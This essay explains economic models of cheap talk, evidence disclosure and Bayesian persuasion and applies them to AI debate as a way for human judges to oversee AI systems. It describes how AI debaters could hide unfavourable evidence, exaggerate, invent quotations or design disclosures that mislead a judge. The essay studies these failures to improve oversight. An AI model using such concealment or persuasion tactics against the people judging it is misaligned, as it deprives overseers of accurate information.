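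Advisers who speak at the same time can sometimes reveal everything. Each reports the exact wait, and the traveller believes them if the reports match. If they differ, the traveller adopts a plan that both advisers dislike. Neither adviser can gain by lying when the other is honest, because their reports would then differ.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) contains the best-known criticism of such equilibria, which a 1999 draft of the paper sets out in detail. It concerns what the traveller believes after a mismatch. If nobody ever lies or errs, mismatches never happen, so the theory allows any interpretation of one, including whichever justifies the punishment. But if each adviser has a small chance of misreading the report, mismatches happen by accident, and a sensible traveller will conclude that one adviser is mistaken and the other is right. If the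 wait is six weeks and the cautious adviser says seven, a traveller who thinks either could be wrong may plan for six and a half. The cautious adviser prefers that to six, so the threat of punishment no longer deters him from saying seven.

Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, replied with a method that tolerates such errors. It divides the range into 100 short intervals and gives each a two-digit label. One adviser reports the first digit and the other reports the second. The labels are arranged so that any two intervals with the same first digit, or the same second digit, are far apart. If one adviser lies, the traveller combines the false digit with the other's true one and ends up too far from the truth to suit an adviser with a small bias. Every pair of digits labels a real interval, so the traveller never has to interpret an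 impossible pair. As the advisers' errors become rarer, the traveller can get arbitrarily close to the truth, provided the range is large enough compared with the biases.

Adding advisers does not remove the need for the right conditions. In the model of *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025), the receiver cannot fully learn the state even from arbitrarily many senders.

Battaglini noted that full revelation would be much easier if the listener could commit in advance to punishing both advisers when their answers differ, even if the punishment no longer made sense by then. Unlike the traveller, an AI developer can build such a commitment into the training reward. But no verdict in a zero-sum debate hurts both sides, so the developer would have to add one, for instance by giving both debaters 1 point when they choose the same answer and 0 when they don't. Telling the truth would then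 be an equilibrium, but so would always saying "two weeks". Copies of one network might settle on either, and the judge could not tell which. Ambrus and Lu's method is no easier to apply, because it requires advisers with limited biases, and a debater is rewarded for winning, however far its answer is from the truth.

### Two advisers and more than one question

Battaglini's own solution works when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the traveller must decide when to apply and how much money to set aside. The first adviser wants the traveller to apply too early and the second wants the traveller to set aside too much, but otherwise each wants what the traveller wants. So the traveller asks the first adviser only about money and the second only about timing.

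The first adviser cannot change the application date by lying about money, and a wrong budget would only give it a plan it likes less, so it tells the truth. The second adviser does the same for the same reason, and together they reveal everything. The size of their biases doesn't matter, because each adviser can influence only the part of the decision on which it agrees with the traveller.

The biases don't have to match two everyday topics so neatly. With quadratic losses, the listener can find a suitable pair of questions whenever the two biases do not lie along a single line, even if they depart from it only slightly. Battaglini's draft mentions the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules argued almost entirely about health and the environment while opponents argued about the economy. Together, the two lobbies still conveyed a good deal of information.

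*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested the idea with 492 participants in Taiwan. In each round, a computer drew one of four states (left-up, left-down, right-up or right-down). Two advisers saw the state and made recommendations, and a receiver then chose one of four actions. When the state was left-up, the players earned the following points.

| Receiver's choice | First adviser | Second adviser | Receiver |
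|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each adviser's favourite outcome differs from the receiver's. But if the second adviser honestly recommends "up" and the receiver follows, the first adviser can choose only between left and right. "Left" earns it 20 points and "right" earns nothing, so it truthfully recommends "left". The second adviser faces the same choice between "up" and "down", so it tells the truth too.

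A receiver who guessed at random would choose correctly 25% of the time. Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, receivers chose correctly 39% of the time with one adviser and 48% with two. In a second pair of games, where each adviser's favourite action always matched the receiver's on one of the two dimensions, the figures were 45% with one adviser and 73% with two.

The largest improvement came from limiting what the advisers could say. When Lai and colleagues let the first adviser recommend only left or right, and the second only up or down, success in the first game rose from 48% to 84%. With four messages available, advisers had often recommended their own favourite, and receivers had sometimes rewarded them for it. Lai and colleagues also tested a version with only three states, so one pair of recommendations pointed to a state that did not exist, and full honesty required the receiver to react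 to that pair in an implausible way. On a slightly stricter measure, which also required the messages to match the state, success fell from 84% to 50%. This supports Battaglini's complaint about equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Lai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vespa and Wilson with a richer set of states, in which advisers tended to exaggerate and receivers usually learned only part of the truth.

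AI debate could easily copy the restriction on messages by giving each debater its own question. The incentives are much harder to copy. Two debaters in a zero-sum game have exactly opposite interests, so their biases lie along a single line, the one arrangement Battaglini's method cannot handle. A developer could change that by giving one debater a small additional goal. But the advisers in Battaglini's model also care about the outcome of the decision, which depends on the facts as well as on the listener's choice. The first adviser tells the truth about money because it does not want the traveller to run short. Alice's reward depends only on whether the judge names her the winner, not on whether the passport arrives in time. For the method to work, the developer would have to reward her based on how the trip turns out, which someone would first have to observe.

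## Evidence that can be shown or withheld

In cheap talk, a liar can say anything an honest debater can, but when evidence can't be faked, the liar can't always show the same evidence. For example, if the passport office signs every page of its backlog report, a debater can support a claim about the wait only with real pages, though a liar can still leave out pages that undermine the claim. Economists study this situation using disclosure games, in which an informed party may hide evidence but cannot forge it.

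### Why hiding evidence can fail

Suppose the traveller might pay a courier to speed up the passport application. An inspector has graded the courier good, middling or poor, and the three grades are equally likely. A good courier delivers 90% of passports in time, a middling one 60% and a poor one 30%. Bob holds the inspector's signed certificate of the grade and wants the judge's estimate of the courier's reliability to be as high as possible. He decides whether to show the certificate after reading it, and he has not committed to a rule in advance. Alice is not involved yet.

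1. If Bob never showed the certificate, the judge would estimate 60%, the average of the three grades. With a good courier Bob can do better by showing it, so he does.
2. Silence now means that the courier is middling or poor, and the judge's estimate after silence falls to 45%. With a middling courier, Bob therefore prefers to show the certificate and get 60%.
3. Silence now means that the courier is poor. The judge estimates 30%, and Bob gains nothing by hiding the certificate.

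The judge learns the grade in every case. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesman who may report his data vaguely but not falsely. The salesman can always show all his data, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. A buyer who reasons correctly about how the salesman reports is also right on average. Since no low estimates exist to offset high ones, the buyer's estimates are never too high either.

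This works only if the buyer is extremely sceptical. In Milgrom's equilibrium, when the salesman's report is vague, the buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with it.

### What an opponent adds

Bob revealed his certificate without any help from Alice, so why have a second debater? Milgrom and Roberts (1985) gave a three-part answer in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*.

- A strategically sophisticated decision maker, who also knows enough about the variables that matter and about what each party wants, may not need the parties to compete.
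- Competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who lacks either that sophistication or that knowledge.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, the decision maker has less need for prior knowledge and sophistication.

In other settings, a good decision requires both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

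The case of a naive judge shows why opposed interests matter. Suppose the judge infers nothing from silence and keeps an estimate of 60% unless someone produces the certificate. The table gives the judge's final estimate.

| Grade | Bob alone | Bob and a second supporter of the courier | Bob against Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (90%) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Middling (60%) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Poor (30%) | 60% | 60% | 30% |

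Two supporters of the courier would both hide a poor grade, so consulting the second doesn't help the judge. Alice wants a low estimate, so she shows it. The judge's starting estimate makes no difference, because whenever silence would leave the judge with a wrong estimate, one of the two opponents gains by correcting it. If the judge started at 70%, for example, Alice would show a middling certificate too.

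The encyclopedia entry *Paul Milgrom* gives conditions under which a court reaches the decision it would make if fully informed. Both parties must have the same information and verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them must prefer that decision. A debate between two opposite answers meets the last condition because the debater with the true answer wants the judge to choose it. This is the most encouraging result for debate about private information, since the judge doesn't need to know the facts or be skilled at reading motives.

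Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also found that an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing the two parties argue, even if his own investigations make him as well informed, on average, as they are. This is because he can choose which party bears the burden of proof, and so learn more when that party fails to meet it.

Experimenters who let software check the debaters' quotations come close to the conditions for a naive judge, but each condition can fail.

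### When silence may be innocent

In the courier example, the judge knows that Bob has a certificate. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If a judge cannot verify this, a debater with bad news can pretend to have no news, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985.

Suppose the inspector visits only half of all couriers, and Bob cannot prove that a courier has not had a visit. Out of 600 couriers, 300 have no certificate, 100 are graded good, 100 middling and 100 poor. Bob shows the good and middling certificates and hides the poor ones, so the judge sees no certificate in 400 cases. The 300 unvisited couriers are reliable 60% of the time on average, and the 100 poor ones 30% of the time, so the judge's best estimate when Bob shows nothing is 52.5%. Showing a poor certificate would lower that estimate to 30%, so Bob keeps it hidden,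 and unravelling stops before the poor grades are revealed. If the inspector visited 90% of couriers, the estimate when Bob shows nothing would fall to 37.5%, but he would still hide the poor grades.

Does an opponent make Bob more forthcoming? Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties who each draw their own evidence and may draw none. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each party hides exactly as much as it would if it were alone. A second party helps the judge only by contributing evidence of its own. Alice will expose Bob's poor certificate if she has a copy, but her presence gives him no reason to show it. (Further trouble arises when neither party knows what the other has seen.)

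In an unfamiliar field, the judge may not know which documents to expect. A judge who has never heard of courier inspections will see nothing suspicious in a missing certificate. Someone supervising an AI system that has read far more than they have is likely to be in this position, where scepticism is a poor substitute for an opponent with access to the same documents.

### Facts that neither debater wants to show

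Even when both debaters have the same documents, neither may have a reason to show them. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska to a traveller, Bob recommends Bali, and both have read a forecast of dangerous storms in both places. The forecast is the most important fact for the traveller, but it does not favour either destination, so neither debater gains by showing it. A developer could let the debaters give a third answer, "stay at home", and reward whichever one defended it successfully.

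Debaters may also both benefit from concealment if their rewards do not add up to a fixed total. Kovařík and Carey give the example of rewarding both agents when both answers look good, which encourages each to overlook the other's faults. The zero-sum reward ruled out several remedies for cheap talk, but it helps here because the debaters cannot both gain by overlooking faults.

### Who goes looking for the evidence

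So far we have assumed that the debaters already have their evidence. In practice a debater may have to search for it, for instance by running queries or experiments, and an opponent can reduce the incentive to search. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, showed this effect for experts who first decide how much to find out and then what to reveal.

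Suppose the question is whether the courier has a licence, and Bob can look for evidence that it does. If he finds some and shows it, the judge will put the chance at 80%. If he shows nothing, a sceptical judge will put it at 40%. With no opponent, showing the evidence therefore raises the judge's estimate by 40 percentage points.

The example now adds Alice. If the courier has no licence, there is a 50% chance that Alice has proof of this. The evidence Bob could have found puts the probability that the courier is unlicensed at 20%, so he should expect Alice to produce proof 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time she produces nothing, and the judge treats this as evidence that the courier is licensed.

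| | Alice produces proof (10%) | Alice produces nothing (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob shows his evidence | 0% | 89% | 80% |
| Bob shows nothing | 0% | 57% | 51% |

Bob's evidence is now worth only 29 points. The judge was too sceptical about Bob's silence, and Alice's failure to produce proof partly corrects that mistake without any effort from Bob. Since Alice faces the same calculation, both may search less for evidence, and the judge may learn less from two poorly informed opponents than from one well-informed advocate.

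The result depends on the assumption that each expert's payoff rises linearly with the judge's estimate. This is true of a debater whose reward equals the judge's stated probability, but not of one rewarded only for winning, because a shift of a few points may decide the outcome when the estimate is near 50% and makes no difference when it is near 90%.

A rule that forces debaters to reveal everything they find would make matters worse. Xu and Suen (2012) point out in *Investment in Concealable Information* that a sender under such a rule has no reason to look for evidence, because good and bad findings would cancel out on average and leave the expected estimate unchanged. In their model, more freedom to conceal evidence can lead to more disclosure.

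### Charging for disclosure or for concealment

Showing evidence can also use up resources. A firm in a lawsuit pays lawyers to sort and redact its documents, and a debater with a word limit gives up space for every quotation. In their 2026 paper, Kartik and colleagues found that this makes an opponent less useful. Bob now withholds some mildly favourable evidence because the benefit is too small to justify showing it. When he stays silent, the judge's estimate is lower than his evidence would justify, but he can expect Alice's messages to move it part of the way back up. He therefore discloses even less than he would alone. The judge gains Alice's evidence but loses some of Bob's, and can end up worse off with both debaters than with one.

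A penalty for concealment has the opposite effect. In January 2015, for example, the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party facing such a penalty hides evidence only when it is much worse than what the judge would assume without seeing it. If there is a second party, the first expects that party's messages to pull the judge's estimate down towards the truth. It therefore gains less from hiding evidence and discloses more, so adding a second party always helps the judge when concealment is penalised.

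Developers of AI debate have some control over this balance. They can exempt quotations from the word limit. They can also log every document a debater opens, check a sample of debates afterwards and penalise debaters who left out important evidence. But the checker would need to recognise which evidence was important, and a harsh enough penalty would recreate Xu and Suen's problem, in which debaters avoid opening the documents.

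### Evidence that can be doctored at a price

Real evidence lies somewhere between the ideal of a signed page and a bare assertion. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses two opponents who know the same facts. Either may misreport them, but incurs a loss that grows with the size of the distortion. The judge then chooses between two options.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge will choose Bali if the passport wait is under six weeks. Bob gains 1 point for winning and loses a quarter of a point in careful forgery for each week he understates the wait, so he will never understate it by more than four weeks. If the true wait is twelve weeks, he would have to understate it by more than six to change the decision, so he tells the truth, and Alice has no need to exaggerate. If the true wait is seven weeks, he loses only half a point by claiming five and may win the debate.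 If forgery lost him twice as much per week, he would give up once the wait reached eight weeks instead of ten.

Vaccari's general results follow the same pattern. The opponents tell the truth about extreme cases. In closer cases, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the judge learns the truth only with some probability. Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium, even those in which the judge always learns the truth. Those equilibria require the judge's beliefs to jump after a tiny change in the reports, and they fail Battaglini's test of allowing for small errors.

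This also limits Shin's case for adversarial procedures. Shin suspected that the case depended on evidence nobody could falsify, and Vaccari confirmed that an investigating judge may do better than two opponents when falsification is possible. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, critics swayed the judge with invented quotations, which suggests that a language model can easily falsify evidence when nothing checks its quotations automatically.

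### Time for only two arguments

Even perfectly verifiable evidence is of little use if the judge has no time to look at it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how a judge should run a debate when the judge can see only some of the evidence. Suppose five inspectors have each compared two couriers, one backed by Alice and the other by Bob. Both debaters have all five reports. The judge wants the courier that most inspectors prefer, but can look at only two reports, and each debater may present only reports that favour their own courier. There are 32 possible combinations of reports, so we can count how many lead to the wrong verdict.

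If Alice speaks alone and wins by showing any two reports in her favour, the judge is wrong in the ten cases where she has exactly two. A stricter rule reduces the mistakes to four by requiring that both reports come from inspectors 1, 2 and 3, or both from inspectors 4 and 5. If Alice has three or more favourable reports, at least two must come from the same group, so she never loses unfairly, and she wins unfairly in only four cases. If both debaters present one report at the same time, the best possible rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes. If Alice goes first and Bob replies, the minimum is three, under the following rule.

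| Alice shows report | Bob wins only if he shows report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, the judge can use a reply to learn about reports that nobody has shown. If Alice shows report 1 and Bob answers with anything but report 2, the judge concludes that report 2 also favours Alice. A judge who only counted reports would see one for each side in 30 of the 32 cases and learn almost nothing. All five reports are equally informative, yet neither report 1 nor report 3 defeats the other.

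People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which city they would cite to counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half chose Manila, presumably because citing Cairo would suggest that education had declined in Manila too. Small surveys like this cannot show that human judges follow anything close to the best rule, and people are unlikely to guess the rule in the table without being told.

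Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a much simpler debate in which the judge never reaches the wrong decision. Alice names three inspectors who she says prefer her courier, without showing their reports. Bob wins if he can show that one of the three preferred his. If Alice has a majority, she can give a true list, which Bob cannot refute. If she doesn't, any three inspectors she names will include at least one whose report refutes her. The judge reads one report at most. The judge can't verify Alice's list on its own, but it commits her to a claim that Bob can disprove if it is false, as her running totals did in the hidden-string game.

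### How many facts the debaters can reveal

Kovařík and Carey's model, feature debate, leaves out commitments of this kind and so isolates the effect of limiting evidence. In it, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer, and then they take turns revealing N features each. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins, by a margin that depends on how much closer it is.

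Each debater has N turns and can reveal one feature per turn. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, debate works because either debater can reveal all of them alone, so both do best by giving the true answer. With N + 1 relevant features, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is 1/2. The debaters have enough turns between them to reveal every relevant feature, but one may not want to, and the other can't reveal them all alone.

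Two debaters might have ten turns each to argue whether a courier meets all eleven conditions of a contract. The courier does meet them, but the judge considers this so unlikely that only proof of all eleven would be convincing. The honest debater has enough turns to prove only ten. The opponent uses its turns to state true but irrelevant facts, and the judge ends up certain of the wrong answer.

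Debate can fail in a different way when no single feature helps either side. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of eleven features are ones and 0 otherwise, and each feature is equally likely to be a one or a zero. The judge gives each answer a probability of 1/2 until someone reveals the last feature, so it is no longer true that one debater always wants to correct the judge. If ones are rare instead, the judge expects no more of them after each one is revealed and becomes confident in an answer, then switches when the next one appears. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging and takes several turns to explain away.

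These examples are extreme, and Kovařík and Carey prove a much better result for questions where a few features matter most. Suppose the answer can vary by at most L, with at most half of that due to the first feature, a quarter to the second, and so on. Even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down. That bound is about 3% of L after 25 rounds and 0.1% after 100.

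A developer usually won't know which kind of question a debate is about. But Kovařík and Carey suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The developer can run the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the verdict depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

### Twelve honest trials and a wrong verdict

Suppose caffeine does not help students learn, and twelve sound trials have tested whether it does. Three large trials happened to find a benefit, and each of these results is four times as likely if caffeine helps as if it doesn't. Nine small trials found no benefit, and each of these results is twice as likely if caffeine doesn't help as if it does. Bob argues that caffeine helps, and Alice argues that it doesn't. Each has time to present three trials. The judge starts at even odds and can multiply these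 ratios because the trials are independent.

| Trials counted | Weight for Bob | Weight for Alice | Chance that caffeine helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six the debaters present | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 89% |
| All twelve | 64 | 2⁹ = 512 | 11% |

Both debaters have presented their best evidence accurately, and the judge is 89% sure of the wrong answer. A sceptical judge who knows that both sides led with their strongest trials can infer only that none of the other six favours Bob by more than four to one or Alice by more than two to one. Together, those six could still multiply the odds by up to 4,096 in Bob's favour or 64 in Alice's. In this example their combined effect is at Alice's end of that range, but the judge has no way to tell.

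In the caffeine debate, Alice and Bob could each accuse the other of hiding something, but the judge would not learn from either accusation what the missing trials found. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, studied a court in which each side may try to persuade the judge that the other has withheld relevant information, and found that this makes verdicts worse unless the court has suitable safeguards.

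She has a better reply, which works like the list of three inspectors. Before Bob's last turn, she says that trials 7 to 12, which neither of them has presented, all found no benefit, and she challenges him to produce one that did. Under the rules, Bob wins if he can. Her claim is true, so he can't, and the judge can count all nine trials in her favor after reading only three. If any of the six had found a benefit, she would not have made the claim, because Bob would have shown that trial and won.

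Bob's failure to answer is informative only if he has read the six trials and still has a turn to use them. The judge also needs a complete register of the trials. Without one, Alice could add an invented thirteenth trial to her list. Bob would have no document to disprove it, and the judge would again have to choose between two unverifiable claims.

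## Competing persuaders who fix their disclosure rules in advance

In the disclosure games, Bob read the courier's certificate and then decided whether to show it. Suppose he must instead choose what kind of inspection to order before anyone knows how good the courier is, and the judge will see the result whatever it is. Economists call this kind of commitment Bayesian persuasion. The judge knows which inspection Bob chose and interprets the result correctly, but Bob can still gain a great deal by choosing well.

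### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a criminal trial. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

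Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

| | Test incriminates | Test clears |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
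| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions.

No other test can do better. A test doesn't change how many defendants are guilty, so the judge's estimates of the chance of guilt must still average 30% across all defendants. She convicts only when her estimate is 50% or above, so she can convict at most 30/50 of defendants, or 60%.

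The test doesn't make the judge right more often. She would have been right about 70 defendants if she had acquitted everyone. With the test, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which also makes 70.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to an AI system that advises a user about several yes-or-no facts. The user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, while the AI system wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. With one fact, this is the prosecutor's problem. With several statistically independent facts, the user still does no better on average than she would without advice. If the facts are correlated, the system may have to reveal something useful to get as many "yes" guesses as it can. In an example with six facts, advice raises the expected number of correct guesses from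 3.1 to 3.9. Advice can never raise that number by more than half. Both figures assume that the AI system, choosing among the rules that are best for it, uses the one that helps the user most. They are therefore upper limits on how useful a lone adviser can be, and it may not help at all.

### An opponent who can order another test

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who can also order any test. If he acted alone, he would order none, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both attorneys can order tests, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium, and the conviction rate is 30%, down from 60% with only the prosecutor.

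This happens because each side can add to what the judge knows but cannot take anything away. If the prosecutor orders the test in the table, the defence can order a second test that separates the 30 innocent defendants from the 30 guilty ones among those the first test incriminates. Ordering a decisive test benefits the defence whenever the judge would convict without being certain, and the prosecutor whenever she would acquit without being certain.

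The result requires that tests cost nothing, that either attorney can order any test, that neither has private information at the start, and that the judge can absorb every result. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that, in general, competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, and identified a condition on the available tests that determines whether it can reduce it.

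Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, note that competing drug companies will not reveal everything if each can reveal information only about its own product and doctors can read the research without effort. Disclosure can improve when reading takes enough effort that a doctor studies only one of the two drugs, because the doctor can switch to the other if the first company holds something back. There is then an equilibrium in which the companies provide as much information as the doctor would have chosen to read.

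The attorneys' interests must also be sufficiently opposed, though they may overlap a little. In another version of the trial, the only question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally, and both attorneys want to keep the CIA's methods from terrorist organisations. If they care only slightly about secrecy, the judge still learns the truth in every equilibrium. If they care moderately, full revelation is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the judge ends up either 25% or 75% sure that the confession was legal.

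### Why opposed persuaders reveal everything

Gentzkow and Kamenica let one side's test depend on the result of the other's. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) showed that opposed persuaders usually reveal everything even if they can commission only studies that are independent of each other, as rival lobbyists might. The argument starts from what each side can guarantee itself.

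1. Either side can commission a study that reveals the whole truth, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation.
2. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can get more than that without pushing the other below its guarantee.
3. In equilibrium, each side therefore gets exactly its full-revelation payoff. In the trial, the judge must convict 30% of defendants.

The judge could convict 30% of defendants without knowing the truth, for example by convicting ten innocent defendants and acquitting ten guilty ones. To rule this out, suppose the defence's study leaves some doubt. The prosecutor can then commission a study with a possible result so incriminating that none of the defence's inconclusive findings would bring the judge below 50%. She would convict some innocent defendants whom full revelation would have cleared, and the conviction rate would rise above 30%.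 Since the rate cannot exceed 30% in equilibrium, the defence's study must leave no doubt.

With two possible states of the world, Ravindran and Cui found that every equilibrium reveals the truth unless each side's payoff is a linear function of the judge's belief. The payoff is linear if a debater's reward equals the probability that the judge assigns to its side. Because the judge's beliefs average out to her starting estimate whatever anyone reveals, every disclosure rule then earns a debater the same average reward, and an equilibrium exists in which both sides say nothing. A reward for winning the verdict jumps when the judge's belief crosses 50%, so it gives the debaters a reason to reveal the truth.

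With more than two states, the judge is guaranteed to learn the exact state only if, for every pair of states, some persuader's payoff is nonlinear between them. This condition fails when there are more states than actions. Suppose the judge has to choose between Alaska and Bali, and the passport wait could be any number of weeks. Waits of nine and twelve weeks both rule out Bali, so once the judge knows that the wait is one of these, neither debater cares which she believes. She may never learn the exact figure, which matters if she later needs it for another decision. But Ravindran and Cui show that, apart from exact ties, she still learns enough to make the best choice between Alaska and Bali.

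They also allowed persuaders to begin with private information. Full revelation still holds for almost all preferences, as long as this information leaves the persuaders at least somewhat uncertain. The result therefore doesn't cover Alice and Bob, who have read the backlog report and know how long the wait is. Competition can also reduce the amount of information revealed if each side has a very limited choice of studies.

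### AI providers whose biases cancel out

Zero-sum persuaders have opposite goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a user who can consult AI systems from several providers, none of which has quite the same goals as she does.

1. Each provider fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its system will respond to any information and any questions.
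2. The user observes the rules and decides how to question the systems.
3. A case arises. The user has some information of her own, and the providers have other information, which they all share.
4. The user talks to each system privately and then acts. Her action and the facts determine everyone's payoff.

Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The main condition is that there are non-negative weights w₁ to w_k, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every a and y,

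|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' utilities, shifted by a constant, is always within ε of the user's utility. Apart from that constant, the user's utility must therefore lie close to the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each backed by a drug company. Each model favours better treatment but also its own company's drug. To add some numbers, suppose there are two companies and each model gets a bonus of 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The average of the two utilities then includes a bonus of 0.1 for either drug. The constant c can remove this, so ε is zero. Now suppose the doctor could also recommend physiotherapy, which neither company sells and which earns no bonus. No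 single constant can correct for all three treatments, and with equal weights the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results about the equilibria of this game. Each compares the user's expected utility with what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider or from full information.

| How the user behaves | Further assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every system and responds optimally | One perfectly aligned provider could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of the aligned provider |
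| Reports her honest estimates each round, and usually but not always picks the action that looks best | Her information and the providers' information overlap, so each is less useful to someone who has the other | Within 2ε of full information, minus further errors |
| Tests every system, then uses only the one that serves her best | None | Within 2ε of the aligned provider |

In the first proof, one provider hypothetically switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user would then learn her best action, whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider can gain by switching, so the switch cannot raise the weighted average of their utilities. Apart from the constant, that average stays within ε of the user's own utility, so her equilibrium utility is at most 2ε less than it would be with an aligned provider. The third result has a similar proof, because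 the user would choose any provider that offered the aligned rule.

The second guarantee is much weaker in practice because its further errors shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, the proof requires more than a hundred trillion rounds to ensure, with 95% reliability, that the user's estimate of each action's value is within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not establish this.

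The providers must also take each other into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a trial in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge's utility is the sum of the two attorneys' utilities, so the condition holds exactly. Suppose each attorney plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor provides no information, because the judge would convict by default. The defence designs a test that, out of 300 defendants, clears all 100 innocent ones and 100 of the 200 guilty ones. The judge acquits everyone the test clears and is right in 200 cases, the same number as if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who anticipated the defence's test would have a reason to expose the guilty defendants it cleared.

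### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect systems can match a user by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios. One prompt stood for the user, and 100 rewordings of it stood for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of the systems' scores had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single system. In a similar test on films, where real people's average ratings stood for the user, the reduction was about 71%. An unweighted average did worse on the films than the best single system, so the weights matter, but the theorems do not require the user to know them.

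These figures are encouraging, but they measure average error, and the theorems depend on ε, the largest error for any action in any state. The average can be small even when a few errors are large. One way to get a small ε is to have many systems whose errors are independent and average out to zero. With ten actions and 100 states, about 2,100 such systems are needed for 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.05, according to the formula Collina and colleagues derive. A real market has far fewer leading providers, and models trained on similar data probably share many errors.

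A second set of simulations tested the game in which the user picks one provider. There were up to six providers, each provider sent a single message, and the user had no information of her own. The providers took turns changing their rules whenever a change would win over the user and leave the provider better off. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equaled it. In most cases, adding a second provider raised her utility substantially.

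An ordinary debate cannot satisfy the condition. Alice's and Bob's rewards depend only on the verdict, so for a given verdict, any weighted average of them is the same whatever the facts are. But the judge's utility for that verdict is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Any fixed number differs from one of these values by at least 0.5, so ε is at least 0.5, and a guarantee within 2ε allows an error as large as the whole scale from 0 to 1. As with Battaglini's method, a developer would have to give the debaters a stake in the outcome of the decision. The zero-sum results are the relevant ones for debaters who care only about winning.

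### Do fixed weights amount to a commitment?

Both sets of results require the persuaders to fix their rules before they learn the facts of a case. Collina and colleagues argue that providers do this when they deploy a model, because training is expensive, the model's weights then stay the same, and the model carries little information from one session to the next.

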